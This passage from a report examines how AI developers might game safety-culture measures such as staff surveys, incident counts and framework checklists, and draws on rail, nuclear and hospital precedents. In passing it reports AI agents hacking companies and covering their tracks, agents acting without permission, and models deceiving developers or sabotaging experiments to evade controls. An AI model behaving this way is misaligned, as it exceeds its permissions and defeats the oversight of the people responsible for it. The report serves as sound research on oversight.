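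The institute has a good argument for marking down companies that don't respond. Its questionnaire has about 35 questions, most of them multiple choice, so answering takes a large company far less effort than Leapfrog's two-week survey takes a hospital. But the institute can't verify the answers and assumes they are true, so a company that describes itself generously will do better than one that stays silent, whatever its culture.

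xAI's fall from a D to an F coincided with its first failure to answer. The staff reused some of its answers from the previous edition to score its whistleblowing policy, which softened the effect. The experts also had other reasons for a low grade, including weak testing for dangerous capabilities and reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of minors. It is therefore hard to say how much its silence cost it.

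### Changes between editions

In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy. A year later, Anthropic had published one too. Anthropic told the institute that a February 2026 update had added more ways to report concerns and a way to ask informally about possible violations.

The index may have encouraged Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy, but there are other plausible causes. California had passed a law requiring large developers to give staff an anonymous reporting channel, and Anthropic had publicly supported it. Anthropic had also signed a European code that lists publishing a whistleblowing policy as an example of good practice. All the companies in the index faced the same pressure to publish, and most still had not done so by mid-2026. Nobody has shown that Anthropic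 would have kept its policy private without the index.

Participation in the questionnaire is more directly tied to the rating, since it has no other purpose. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the winter edition for the first time. The total stayed at five in the summer, because Meta joined as xAI dropped out. Meta's grade rose from D to D+, although the experts also credited it with a more detailed safety framework.

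Reputational pressure did not stop companies from weakening their promises. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have diluted or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models become too dangerous (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic kept its C+ and first place even though it had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one that depends partly on its competitors. One expert said Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

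Comparisons between editions are imprecise. The summer 2026 edition added an expert to the panel and two indicators, one on major incidents and one on military use. Four companies' grades fell, but these changes, rather than worse behaviour, could explain some of the decline.

### Scoring the text of safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, took a narrower approach in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk culture is one of six governance topics, alongside decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency.

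The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, where the median was 20%. Governance is therefore the area where companies could improve most by copying one another.

The study assesses whether a company's framework contains a commitment, and the researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what the company does. A company at the median could therefore triple its score by copying its competitors' best passages, even if nobody there changed how they worked. The researchers also suggest an improvement for every company on every criterion, 780 in all. These suggestions are as useful to a company that only wants a better score as to one that wants to manage risk better.

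The scores can also be too low. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. A company where a respected executive already does this job would get no credit if its framework didn't mention the role.

Written commitments still have some value. Staff can quote them to a manager who wants to cut corners, and outsiders can notice when a company removes them. They also have legal force in California, where a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That should discourage promises a company does not intend to keep, but it also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A more specific promise would improve a company's rating but make a violation easier to prove. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions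 like pausing development.

The two ratings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks, although the institute's own experts decide the grades. If SaferAI's criteria overlook an important part of culture, the institute's index may well overlook it too.

### What laws and codes require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of the main legal instruments that addresses risk culture by name. It is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit in Measure 8.3 to promoting a healthy risk culture, so that the people responsible for managing serious risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach". The measure's examples of such a culture include leaders who treat risk as a priority, staff who can challenge decisions,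 incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and yearly reminders to workers of the whistleblowing policy.

These examples describe culture well, but a company can follow several of them by sending emails and publishing a policy. They also leave open how a regulator would recognise a company that promoted a healthy culture but failed to produce one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, which contains this measure. Meta declined to sign.

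Three American states have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. In the framework, developers give their own account of, among other things, the internal governance practices they use to make sure they follow it. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any significant change within 30 days, along with a justification.

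California and Illinois also protect employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Developers in both states must provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates. These rules bear more directly on safety culture because they change what a worried employee can safely do. The Future of Life Institute does not list an equivalent provision in New York's law.

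Incident reports are another kind of evidence. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Under the European code, developers have 2 to 15 days to report, depending on severity, and then provide regular updates and a final report.

The California and New York definitions are too narrow for these reports to say much about culture. Four kinds of event count:

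- somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that significantly raises catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can be a near miss. If an AI agent escaped its restrictions without hurting or deceiving anyone, the developer might not have to report it. Most developers will probably report few or no incidents in a typical year, so incident counts will hardly distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

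None of the provisions the institute lists requires a developer to measure its culture, by staff survey or otherwise. This gives companies no mandatory score to inflate, but it also leaves regulators with little direct evidence of whether staff feel able to object when a release is running late.

### Unpublished staff surveys

The index does suggest one direct measurement. Its description of good practice calls for at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The evidence on reporting culture given to the experts contains no such result for any of the nine companies. Some companies may survey their staff privately, as many large employers do.

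xAI's framework says that the company intends to publish an employee survey, but on important future developments in AI. That could reveal how worried its staff are about the technology without showing whether they feel able to say so to a manager.

The 70% benchmark would need more detail before it could be used to compare companies, because it does not specify a response rate or which staff should answer. If 200 of a company's 2,000 employees responded and 140 agreed, the company could report 70%, although only 7% of its employees had said that they could raise concerns without fear. A company-wide average could also hide fear in a team of 30 people who test models for dangerous capabilities, and their answers would matter most.

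### Incidents that companies disclose by choice

Some developers also publish reports on how people have misused their models, for example to run influence campaigns or break into computer systems. The index lists at least eight such reports from OpenAI since early 2024, three from Anthropic, one from Google and none from the other six companies.

A rating that counted disclosed incidents would therefore rank OpenAI among the worst companies and Mistral among the best, but the index does the opposite. It gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind grades between B- and B+ for information sharing, and gave no other company more than a D+. The experts also credited Alibaba Cloud with properly addressing an incident in which an AI agent had acted without permission.

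Rewarding disclosure is sensible, but the number of reports is a limited sign of good culture. OpenAI has far more users than Mistral, so it has more misuse to find. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and a report about foreign hackers is much less embarrassing than one about managers skipping a safety check. Reports of a company's own mistakes would be better evidence of its culture, but a raw count would penalize those too.

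Developers share some information confidentially, much as nuclear plants do through INPO. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information, but did not say which companies or what kinds of incident were involved. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether all four contribute or one does most of the reporting.

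### Audits and outside access

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer complies with the section of the law on safety frameworks. Whistleblower protections are in a different section, so the audit apparently does not have to cover them. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its published procedures without asking any employee whether it is safe to criticise those procedures.

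Anthropic has voluntarily promised something similar. About once a year, it will commission an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its framework, but the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI's framework provides for independent audits of its security controls. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not describe any internal or external audit function.

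Outside testers already examine several companies' models before release, but they study what the models can do rather than how the company makes decisions. Their independence varies. Google DeepMind pays its testers, though it says payment never depends on their conclusions. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from pre-release testing, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its own reports. Similar terms would be a serious weakness in a culture audit, because the most important findings would often concern the executives who had to approve publication.

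Employees can check some of their company's claims if they know what those claims are. Anthropic says it will share unredacted risk reports with many of its staff. An engineer who reads that a safeguard is in place may know that it is not, and can report the discrepancy through the company's anonymous channel. This check depends on the engineer trusting the channel, and Anthropic scored zero in the index for monitoring whether people who use it suffer retaliation.

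## What the cases share and what they predict for AI developers

AI developers have published very little about their safety culture, so there is hardly any direct evidence of how they would behave if a culture measure carried heavy consequences. Railways, power plants and hospitals have more experience with such measures.

| Case and measure | Who produced the data | Who saw it | Stakes | Response | How it came to light | Strength of the evidence |
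|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Rail's accident rate | Staff, managers and contractors | The company, the regulator and the public | League tables, certificates and contracts | Under-reporting and reclassification | Too few minor injuries for each major one | Strong that it happened, weaker on how much |
| Injury rate at TVA's nuclear plants | The contractor's medical case manager | TVA and OSHA | Over $2.5 million in bonuses | Fraud | An OSHA citation, then medical records and testimony | Very strong, but a single case |
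| Injury rates at American manufacturers | Workers and employers | Employers, OSHA, insurers and some customers | Prizes, premiums and contracts | Suspected under-reporting | Experts' opinions | Weak, and two studies found no effect |
| Reactor scram rate | Plant owners, with checks by the NRC | The public | More inspections | Feared delays in shutting down | Nobody has documented a case | Weak |
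| One nuclear plant's maintenance backlog | Plant staff | The plant and the NRC | Pressure from the NRC | Staff held back job requests | INPO's visitors spotted unlisted defects | Moderate |
| INPO's plant grades | Visiting inspectors | Chief executives and an insurer | Premiums and standing among peers | Suspected leniency | Outsiders cannot check | Very little either way |
| Leapfrog's culture practices | Hospitals | The public | A letter grade | Topping out, perhaps exaggeration | Researchers looked at the scores | Strong for topping out, weak for exaggeration |
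| Medicare's 25 statements | Hospitals | The public | A public score | Not yet known | First scores came out in November 2026 | None yet |

In the cases with the best evidence of gaming, the people being judged also produced the figures. Plant owners report their own scrams too, but the NRC can check them against separate event reports. INPO's inspectors decide its grades themselves. Neither measure has a documented case of gaming, although nobody outside INPO is in a position to detect gaming of its grades.

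Senior managers may not know that their figures are wrong. RSSB found no evidence that Network Rail's directors had told anyone to hide injuries. But the directors had not considered how staff might respond to the league tables, and some panellists who discussed the review's findings said directors welcomed good news and became defensive about bad news. Executives at an AI company could likewise publish a misleading score in good faith.

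### How the cases differ

The fear that explains most of the missing reports at Network Rail is connected to the financial motive that explains the fraud at TVA's plants. Front-line railway staff told RSSB that neither the accident target nor the league table would be enough to stop them from reporting an injury. Their managers felt much more pressure from the rankings and certificates, and some passed it on by giving bad shifts or no overtime to people who reported accidents. Small prizes for workers may matter less than what their managers stand to lose. That would fit the two studies GAO found, neither of which detected an effect of incentive programmes on reporting.

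Whether an organisation suppresses information or inflates its score to the maximum depends largely on the kind of indicator. Managers can lower a count of bad events by leaving some out, and they can raise a score on a checklist of good practices by answering generously. Suppression is usually worse for safety because the organisation loses warnings it needs. Inflated scores mainly harm outsiders, who can no longer tell a careful organisation from a careless one.

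The cases also differ in whether anyone has observed the effect. Injuries went unreported at Network Rail, but an operator hesitating to scram a reactor because of an indicator is still hypothetical. Predictions for AI developers that rely on the scram debate are therefore more speculative. All the predictions below are inferences, since none of the cases involves an AI company.

### Staff survey scores

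Suppose a company has 100 employees and asks them whether they can raise safety concerns without fear. Eighty answer, and 60 of those say yes, so the company reports 75%. The next year nobody has changed their mind, but 15 of the 20 who said no don't answer, so the score rises to 60 out of 65, or 92%.

In general, if *F* people would answer favourably, *U* unfavourably, and *s* of the critics stay silent,

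score = *F* ÷ (*F* + *U* − *s*).

A company can pass a cut-off because a few critics didn't answer. A company with 50 favourable answers out of 80 scores 63% and misses the 70% benchmark in the AI Safety Index. If nine critics don't answer, it scores 50 out of 71, or 70.4%, and passes.

The easiest way for managers to improve a survey score is to make criticism feel risky. At Network Rail, a cross-section of staff answered a culture questionnaire positively while many of their colleagues were afraid to report injuries.

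Something similar could happen at OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and unsure which conduct was still acceptable. OpenAI disputes their account. The company said it had fired them for repeatedly mishandling sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

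The three have an interest in their version of events, and their claim about their colleagues' fear is second-hand. But staff can become cautious even if they are wrong about why somebody lost their job. Network Rail's workers were mostly mistaken about how the attendance policy treated accidents, but RSSB found that their belief still discouraged reporting. If OpenAI had published a staff survey in October, fear could have raised the score by keeping critics quiet.

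There are two good reasons to doubt this prediction. First, critics may be keener to respond than contented staff. If 20 of the 60 contented people in the example had not responded, the score would have fallen to 40 out of 60 respondents, or 67%. Second, AI researchers have been unusually willing to speak out. NPR reports that more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for slower development, and Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI. Still, joining a thousand others in a public letter is safer than criticising your own manager in a survey of a small team, and the letter came before the firings.

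Some writers on AI would attach much higher stakes to such measures. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that governments could require developers to provide evidence of their safety culture, or to score highly enough on independent assessments. Its example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends experts to review nuclear plants and suggest improvements. A required score would change the purpose of such a review, because staff who described a problem frankly could put the company's permission to operate at risk. Independent assessors would at least stop managers from choosing whom to survey. INPO also uses outside inspectors to judge plants, and its worst grade has led to shutdowns, so high stakes may work when the company does not produce the data.

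### Concerns and near misses

How people game a count of reported concerns depends on whether readers consider a high number good or bad. If readers consider it bad, the easiest response is to record events as something else. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that developers count cases where AI systems try to subvert research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour. They intend the count to show how much supervision automated research needs, but readers could easily start treating it as a safety score.

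An incident of AI subversion can be hard to define, because a system that appears subversive may have received a vague instruction or lacked the ability to do the task. A team leader could therefore log a sabotaged experiment as an ordinary bug. Network Rail's managers had similar freedom when they decided whether to record a lost-time injury for an injured worker on light duties.

If readers take a high number of reports as a sign of openness, companies can pad the count. According to RSSB, one Network Rail unit reportedly did this by counting each needle separately, until the next version of the league table closed the loophole. An AI developer could do the same on a much larger scale by having software log every blocked command from an AI agent as a near miss.

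AI developers seem more likely to reclassify incidents than to pad their incident counts, because customers and journalists will probably treat a large number of incidents as bad news. The AI Safety Index has rewarded disclosure, which gives developers a modest incentive in the other direction.

Developers may not bother to manipulate incident counts if they can withhold them. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the public currently hears about AI companies' safety incidents only when the companies choose to disclose them. This is slightly overstated, since California already requires reports of the most serious incidents. Outsiders can also discover some incidents themselves. If an AI agent breaks into a company, that company may have its own records of the attack, which the developer cannot reclassify.

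### Staff and computing power for safety

A company decides what to call safety work, so the share of staff or computing power it devotes to safety may be a less solid measure than the cost of people and chips suggests.

Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000 researchers work on safety, or 10%. The company could reach 20% by hiring more safety researchers, but it has two cheaper options:

- It can relabel 100 people who already adjust how its chatbot responds to customers, which gives 200 out of 1,000.
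- It can replace 500 of the other 900 researchers with AI agents, which gives 100 out of 500.

The amount of safety work stays the same in both cases. The second company may have cut those jobs to save money rather than to game the measure.

Computing power is just as easy to relabel. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting how companies divide it among activities such as evaluation, experiments, internal use, serving customers and several stages of training. None of these categories is called safety, and some combine safety and commercial work. For example, training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may define the categories differently, which would make their figures hard to compare.

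The closest precedent is the Network Rail contractors who shifted working hours between projects. A company could also inflate the numerator by repeatedly running safety tests that its model always passes. That would resemble the conduct of the nuclear plant owner that, according to the NRC, took improper steps that affected a published indicator.

Padding a metric with real computing power may be too expensive to be worthwhile, and companies already track computing use closely to control costs. Relabelling staff costs almost nothing, but outsiders can partly check it. Chan and colleagues note that some headcount figures are available from public sources such as LinkedIn. If a researcher counted as safety staff has a profile that lists a product role, that could cast doubt on the company's figure.

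### Launches delayed for safety

If a rating rewarded companies for delaying launches, the easiest response would be to set an unrealistic date, miss it, and announce that the model needs more safety testing. A company could also blame safety for a delay caused by a bug or a shortage of chips. Outsiders can see when a reactor stops producing power, but they usually don't know when a company meant to release a model.

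The nuclear indicators offer some support for this prediction, because they too depend on what counts as "planned". But the disputes over that definition involve ambiguous rules, not proven gaming. The reclassified injuries at Network Rail are better evidence that organisations use such ambiguity when the stakes are high.

The opposite and more serious danger is that staff might hesitate to ask for a delay if investors or customers saw it as a failure. According to the NRC's account of INPO's letter, INPO worried about this with both scrams and forced outages, and it blamed pressure from state regulators and the public as well as from the NRC. A forced outage resembles a delayed launch because both cost the company sales.

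There is evidence from Network Rail that fear can have this effect. The company's procedure let workers raise a concern about a job that seemed unsafe and have it dealt with before they started, but RSSB found that some staff did not feel able to use it. An engineer at an AI developer who wants to postpone a launch is in much the same position, though more money is at stake.

A company is unlikely to hold back a finished model just to improve a safety score, because it would lose sales and might let a competitor release first. It would be more tempted to cite safety as the reason for an existing delay, but that could prompt customers to ask what was wrong with the model. The count would also be too small to mean much, since with four major launches a year, a single delay raises the share delayed from 0% to 25%.

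### Checklists of practices

Checklists are the easiest of the five measures to game, because a company can often satisfy an item by writing a document. Most hospitals gave themselves perfect marks on nearly all of Leapfrog's practices.

AI companies can already earn credit for safety culture without changing how they treat their staff. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for risk culture because its safety framework mentions surveying employees about future developments in AI, though that survey need not ask anyone about safety at xAI. They also gave the company 75% for speak-up culture, based on two sentences about anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. These scores are not mistakes, because the researchers were scoring the text of the frameworks.

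Recent writing on AI safety culture mostly supports this concern. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from industrial disasters, warns against treating culture as a component that a company can install to reduce risk by a predictable amount. If that is right, even honest compliance with a checklist may achieve little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advises auditors to check whether a company has safety policies and also whether it actively looks for hidden faults before they cause incidents. Both arguments imply that a full set of policies is weak evidence of a good culture, though neither shows that AI companies will game checklists.

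Companies' scores may not approach the maximum for some time. The median framework in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored 18%, which leaves plenty of room for real improvement. Companies also have a reason not to promise everything, since California can penalise a large developer that violates its own framework. The experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index can mark them down for their conduct, as they did with Meta. In the index's July edition, the Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behaviour or their positions on legislation.

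### What is different about AI developers

AI developers' safety teams can be small, which makes surveys easier to game. In a team of 30, one person's answer accounts for more than 3 percentage points of the result. If the company publishes results by team, a manager may also be able to guess who the critics are, and critics who expect this may keep quiet.

The effect of a mobile workforce is harder to predict. A researcher who can easily find another job has less to fear than a track worker on a zero-hours contract, and former staff can tell journalists what happened. But critics who leave also miss the next survey. In the earlier example, the score rises from 75% to 92% whether the 15 critics stay silent or resign. The response rate falls from 80% to 65% if they stay silent, which might make readers suspicious, but only to 76% if they resign.

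Companies can also restrict what former staff say. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which limit criticism of a company. Staff mobility probably makes serious concealment harder overall, but it makes survey scores less reliable.

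Many AI staff own shares in their employer, so a safety scandal would cost them money. Someone with $1 million in shares would lose $10,000 if the share price fell 1%. That is a hundred times the $100 prize that might tempt a factory worker to hide a sprained wrist. One anonymous survey answer will not move the share price, so equity should affect surveys less than it affects public whistleblowing.

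Selling shares can also make staff less dependent on their employer. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic employees have cashed out $14 billion. Employees who have made that much from their shares can afford to lose their jobs, unlike most of the workers who stayed silent at Network Rail. Equity therefore probably makes gaming the metrics easier while staff are waiting to sell, and harder once they have sold.

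Staff may also have enough influence to change executives' decisions. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages to describe one such case. A company that depends on a few hundred hard-to-replace researchers would take a risk by publishing a survey result that those researchers knew was false.

The small number of leading developers makes statistical checks difficult. The rail regulator could compare Network Rail's injuries with those in construction and mining, but nobody knows how many near misses a normal AI company should have. Rankings also put more pressure on each company when only nine are ranked. But a regulator could examine nine companies closely, whereas Medicare cannot send a team to every hospital for weeks. For now, the small number probably helps companies that want to game their scores, because no regulator carries out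 such examinations.

Frequent reorganisation makes gaming easier. Metrics become harder to compare over time, since a safety team that merges with a product team leaves no consistent headcount to follow. Reorganisation can also make people afraid to speak up, as it did at Network Rail. An AI company that keeps moving people between teams could unintentionally cause the same fear.

A company that wants to game its figures probably benefits most from the lack of an agreed record of harmful events. Investigators exposed Cardin's false classifications by comparing them with medical records, and researchers could compare hospitals' claims with infection rates. A worrying result in an AI company's internal test injures no one, so if the team leader calls it a bug, there may be no evidence outside the company to contradict that.

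AI agents could supply part of the missing record. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs of their work and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with people. A manager can persuade a worker not to mention a sprained wrist, but would have to delete or ignore a log to hide what an agent did. Agents also make some gaming easier, since they can draft the policies, training materials and meeting papers that a checklist requires. As agents take over more work, staff surveys will cover less of what happens at the company.

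Logs help outsiders only if the company keeps them and lets somebody read them. They can also be incomplete, because an AI system may try to avoid detection. According to NPR, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies over the summer and tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI later let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack on the software company Hugging Face. Their report showed how large the attack had been, although they called the investigation brief.

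## Indicator designs that resist gaming

Gaming is easiest for an organisation that collects its own figures, knows exactly which ones it will be judged on and holds the only records that could contradict them. Regulators and industry bodies outside AI have tried to remove each of these advantages. Some of their designs make false figures harder to produce, and others reduce the incentive to do so.

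### Paired indicators

Managers can often improve one measure at the expense of something it doesn't cover. A paired indicator adds a second measure that gets worse when that happens. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses such a pair to judge how well nuclear plants prepare for emergencies.

In an emergency drill, staff must classify the event, notify the authorities outside the plant and recommend ways to protect the public. The first indicator is the percentage of these tasks that staff completed accurately and on time in drills and real events over the past two years. It turns white below 90% and yellow below 70%.

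A plant could reach 90% with one excellent team. The NRC describes this worry in explaining the design: the same people might perform every year after being coached through "dress rehearsals". The second indicator is therefore the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill or real event in the same two years, and it turns white below 80%. For staff whose jobs include the three tasks, the NRC counts participation only if the drill also counts towards the success rate, so a plant cannot save the scored drills for its best team and get participation credit for the others through unscored ones.

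Suppose a plant has 100 key staff and sends only its best 20 to drills. They might get 98% of tasks right, but participation would be 20%, well into yellow. To be green on both indicators, the plant has to involve at least 80 people and count their mistakes.

Holding more drills can raise the success rate. The NRC estimated that a typical plant would have about 60 tasks a year, or 120 over two years. If staff fail 14 of the 120, their success rate is 88% and the indicator is white. If managers then add drills with 30 more tasks and staff fail only one, the rate rises to 135 out of 150, or 90%, which is green. NRC staff discussed limiting the number of tasks that count, but decided against it because they wanted the extra practice. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the measured and unmeasured work support each other.

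This works only if the drills are realistic and the marking is honest. Plants largely assess their own drills, although the NRC inspects those assessments. Managers could choose easy scenarios or overlook a late notification. They could also offset one disastrous drill with many easy ones, because a cluster of failures matters less when the total number of tasks is larger. The rules also leave some room for argument. NEI (2018) pointed out that one site might have to check the accuracy of an entry that another site's notification form lacks.

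The NRC tested the success rate on 1994–1997 data from 70 plants and found that it generally identified those whose emergency preparation was already getting worse. But the data predated the indicator, so the test could not show how plants would behave once they were judged on it. The 80% limit for participation was not based on historical data, and some inspectors thought it too lenient to mean much.

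Staff surveys at AI developers would be harder to game if the share of favourable answers were paired with a minimum response rate. A company with 2,000 employees can meet the AI Safety Index's 70% benchmark with 140 favourable answers if 200 people respond. If at least 80% of staff had to respond, it would need at least 1,120 favourable answers, or 56% of its staff. Critics could no longer improve the result much by staying silent. However, managers would have a reason to press people to respond, and frightened staff might then give the answer they thought was safe.

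The NRC also rejected some simpler emergency indicators. For example, it decided against measuring how much training a plant had completed, because finishing a course does not guarantee that somebody can do the job. The same objection applies to counting how many AI researchers have taken a course on safety culture.

### Independent collection and random audits

Pairing indicators is little use if managers can falsify both. An outside body can avoid this by collecting the data itself, as NRC inspectors do when they record findings. If the organisation has to supply the data, outsiders can at least check a sample.

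How much checking is enough depends on what the organisation stands to gain. A company that cares only about money will misreport when

*g* > *p* × *F*,

where *g* is the gain from a false figure, *p* is the probability that somebody detects and proves it, and *F* is the penalty. Suppose a better safety grade would bring a developer $2 million in contracts. A regulator audits a random 10% of companies each year, and an audit has a 50% chance of exposing a false figure, so *p* is 5%. With a penalty of $1 million, the expected cost of lying is only $50,000. The penalty that would remove the profit falls quickly as audits become more common.

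| Companies audited each year | Chance of detection (*p*) | Penalty needed to cancel a $2 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $40 million |
| 50% | 25% | $8 million |
| 100% | 50% | $4 million |

California can fine a large developer at most $1 million for one violation of the developer's own safety framework. That would not be enough to deter gaming even if detection were certain.

A contractor at the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear plants gained about $2.5 million in bonuses through falsified injury records and later paid $6.2 million over the fraud. On those figures alone, the fraud was financially worthwhile for a company that put its chance of getting caught below about 40%. The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the prison sentence of the manager who falsified the records, both of which would make fraud less attractive.

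Punishing bad results can increase the temptation to lie. If a regulator fines companies for reporting that staff are afraid to speak up, a company that falsifies its survey results avoids the fine as well as damage to its reputation. Penalties for false reporting should therefore be much heavier than the consequences of an honest bad result.

The formula describes an executive deciding whether to sign a false statement. It fits Network Rail track workers much less well, because many of them kept quiet out of fear or confusion about the rules. Threatening them with penalties for not reporting could have made the fear worse.

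Random sampling works best against widespread falsification. Suppose a developer has 400 incident records and has wrongly downgraded 20 of them. An auditor who picks 30 at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one. If the developer has downgraded only its most embarrassing incident, the chance is 7.5%.

Checking incident records will not reveal an incident that nobody recorded. The auditor needs to start from a different source, as OSHA's inspectors did when they compared injury logs with medical records. At an AI developer, the auditor could randomly sample AI agents' activity logs, look for events that staff should have reported, and check whether the incident records include them. The auditor could use a ratio like the one that exposed under-reporting at Network Rail to decide where to look first.

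The errors OSHA's audits found are reason enough to check, but they do not show how many more there would have been without the threat of an audit. A company can weaken an audit by choosing the auditor, negotiating a narrow scope or getting enough notice to tidy its records. Auditors who examine only documents may miss fear among staff, so they would also need to interview employees they choose themselves.

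### Undisclosed or changing measures

In 2004, after health service organisations in England had gamed published performance indicators, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood recommended making assessments more random, even though this would make them less transparent. They compared this to an exam in which students have to study the whole syllabus because they do not know which questions will come up. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) worked out when this kind of uncertainty helps.

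Their model extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's. An agent has two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer does not know which. The employer wants a reasonable amount of both. If the pay formula is simple and the agent knows it in advance, the agent has a reason to concentrate on the easier task.

The employer could try to correct this by paying more for whichever task the agent finds harder. But an agent who finds that task easy would like the same contract even better, and would choose it to neglect the other task. This is why, as Ederer and colleagues prove, no set of transparent linear contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks.

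The alternative is to choose at random, with equal probability, between two formulas:

pay = *α* + *βx*₁ + *kβx*₂ or pay = *α* + *βx*₂ + *kβx*₁.

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are measured performance on the two tasks, *α* is fixed pay and *β* is the strength of the reward. The constant *k*, between −1 and 1, sets how much the less important task counts. The agent knows both formulas but not which one will apply. An agent who dislikes risk will protect themselves by doing some of each task.

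Suppose an AI developer can improve its written whistleblowing policy or the way its managers treat critics, and a point on the second costs 25% more than a point on the first. A budget that buys 10 points on the policy alone would buy about 4.4 points on each.

| What the rater counts | Score if the company improves only the policy | Score if it improves both |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the two, announced in advance | 5 | 4.4 |
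| One of the two, chosen by a coin toss afterwards | 10 or 0 | 4.4 |

If the company knows the rater will use the average, it does best by improving only the policy. If the rater will toss a coin, a company that dislikes risk may prefer to improve both and get a guaranteed 4.4. But if treating critics better costs three times as much per point, improving both gives a score of only 2.5, and the company would have to dislike risk much more to choose it.

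The mathematical results have similar limits. Transparent contracts do better if the employer already knows the agent's preferences, the agent is not averse enough to risk, or the employer has little need for both tasks. Opaque contracts can do better when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when the agent strongly dislikes risk and the measurements contain little random error. Even then, the employer has to pay the agent for bearing extra risk. Ederer and colleagues also consider only simple linear formulas. They note that a sufficiently complicated transparent contract could achieve the same effort at lower cost, but would be hard to describe and understand.

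A safety rater cannot pay companies to accept the extra risk, so a company that dislikes uncertainty may refuse to take part. A large company may also care less about one unlucky grade than an employee cares about one unlucky pay cheque.

Most of the practical evidence is about gaming when the criteria are published. American law schools, for example, enrolled fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 *U.S. News*, the magazine that ranked them, signalled that it would become less open about its method. These examples show why a rater might want to keep its method secret, but they don't show that doing so reduces gaming.

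Secret criteria are also less fair, because a company cannot prepare for a standard it has not seen and will struggle to challenge its grade. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rater chose the weights after seeing which companies they would favour. This would be a particular problem if the rater depended on those companies for money.

A rater could avoid much of this by publishing every possible measure in advance, drawing some by lot in public at the end of the year, and then publishing the full calculation. In theory, companies only need to be uncertain about which measures will count while they are deciding how to spend their effort. A lottery would give companies no reason to improve anything missing from the list, and it would not prevent them from lying about their performance on the listed measures.

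### Restricted disclosure: the UK banking culture survey

Another approach is to collect good data but limit who sees it. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission recommended a professional body for British banking. The Banking Standards Board began work in 2015 as a voluntary membership organisation and became the Financial Services Culture Board (FSCB) in 2021. Its annual staff survey received around 380,000 responses from 47 organisations between 2016 and 2022, according to an FSCB review.

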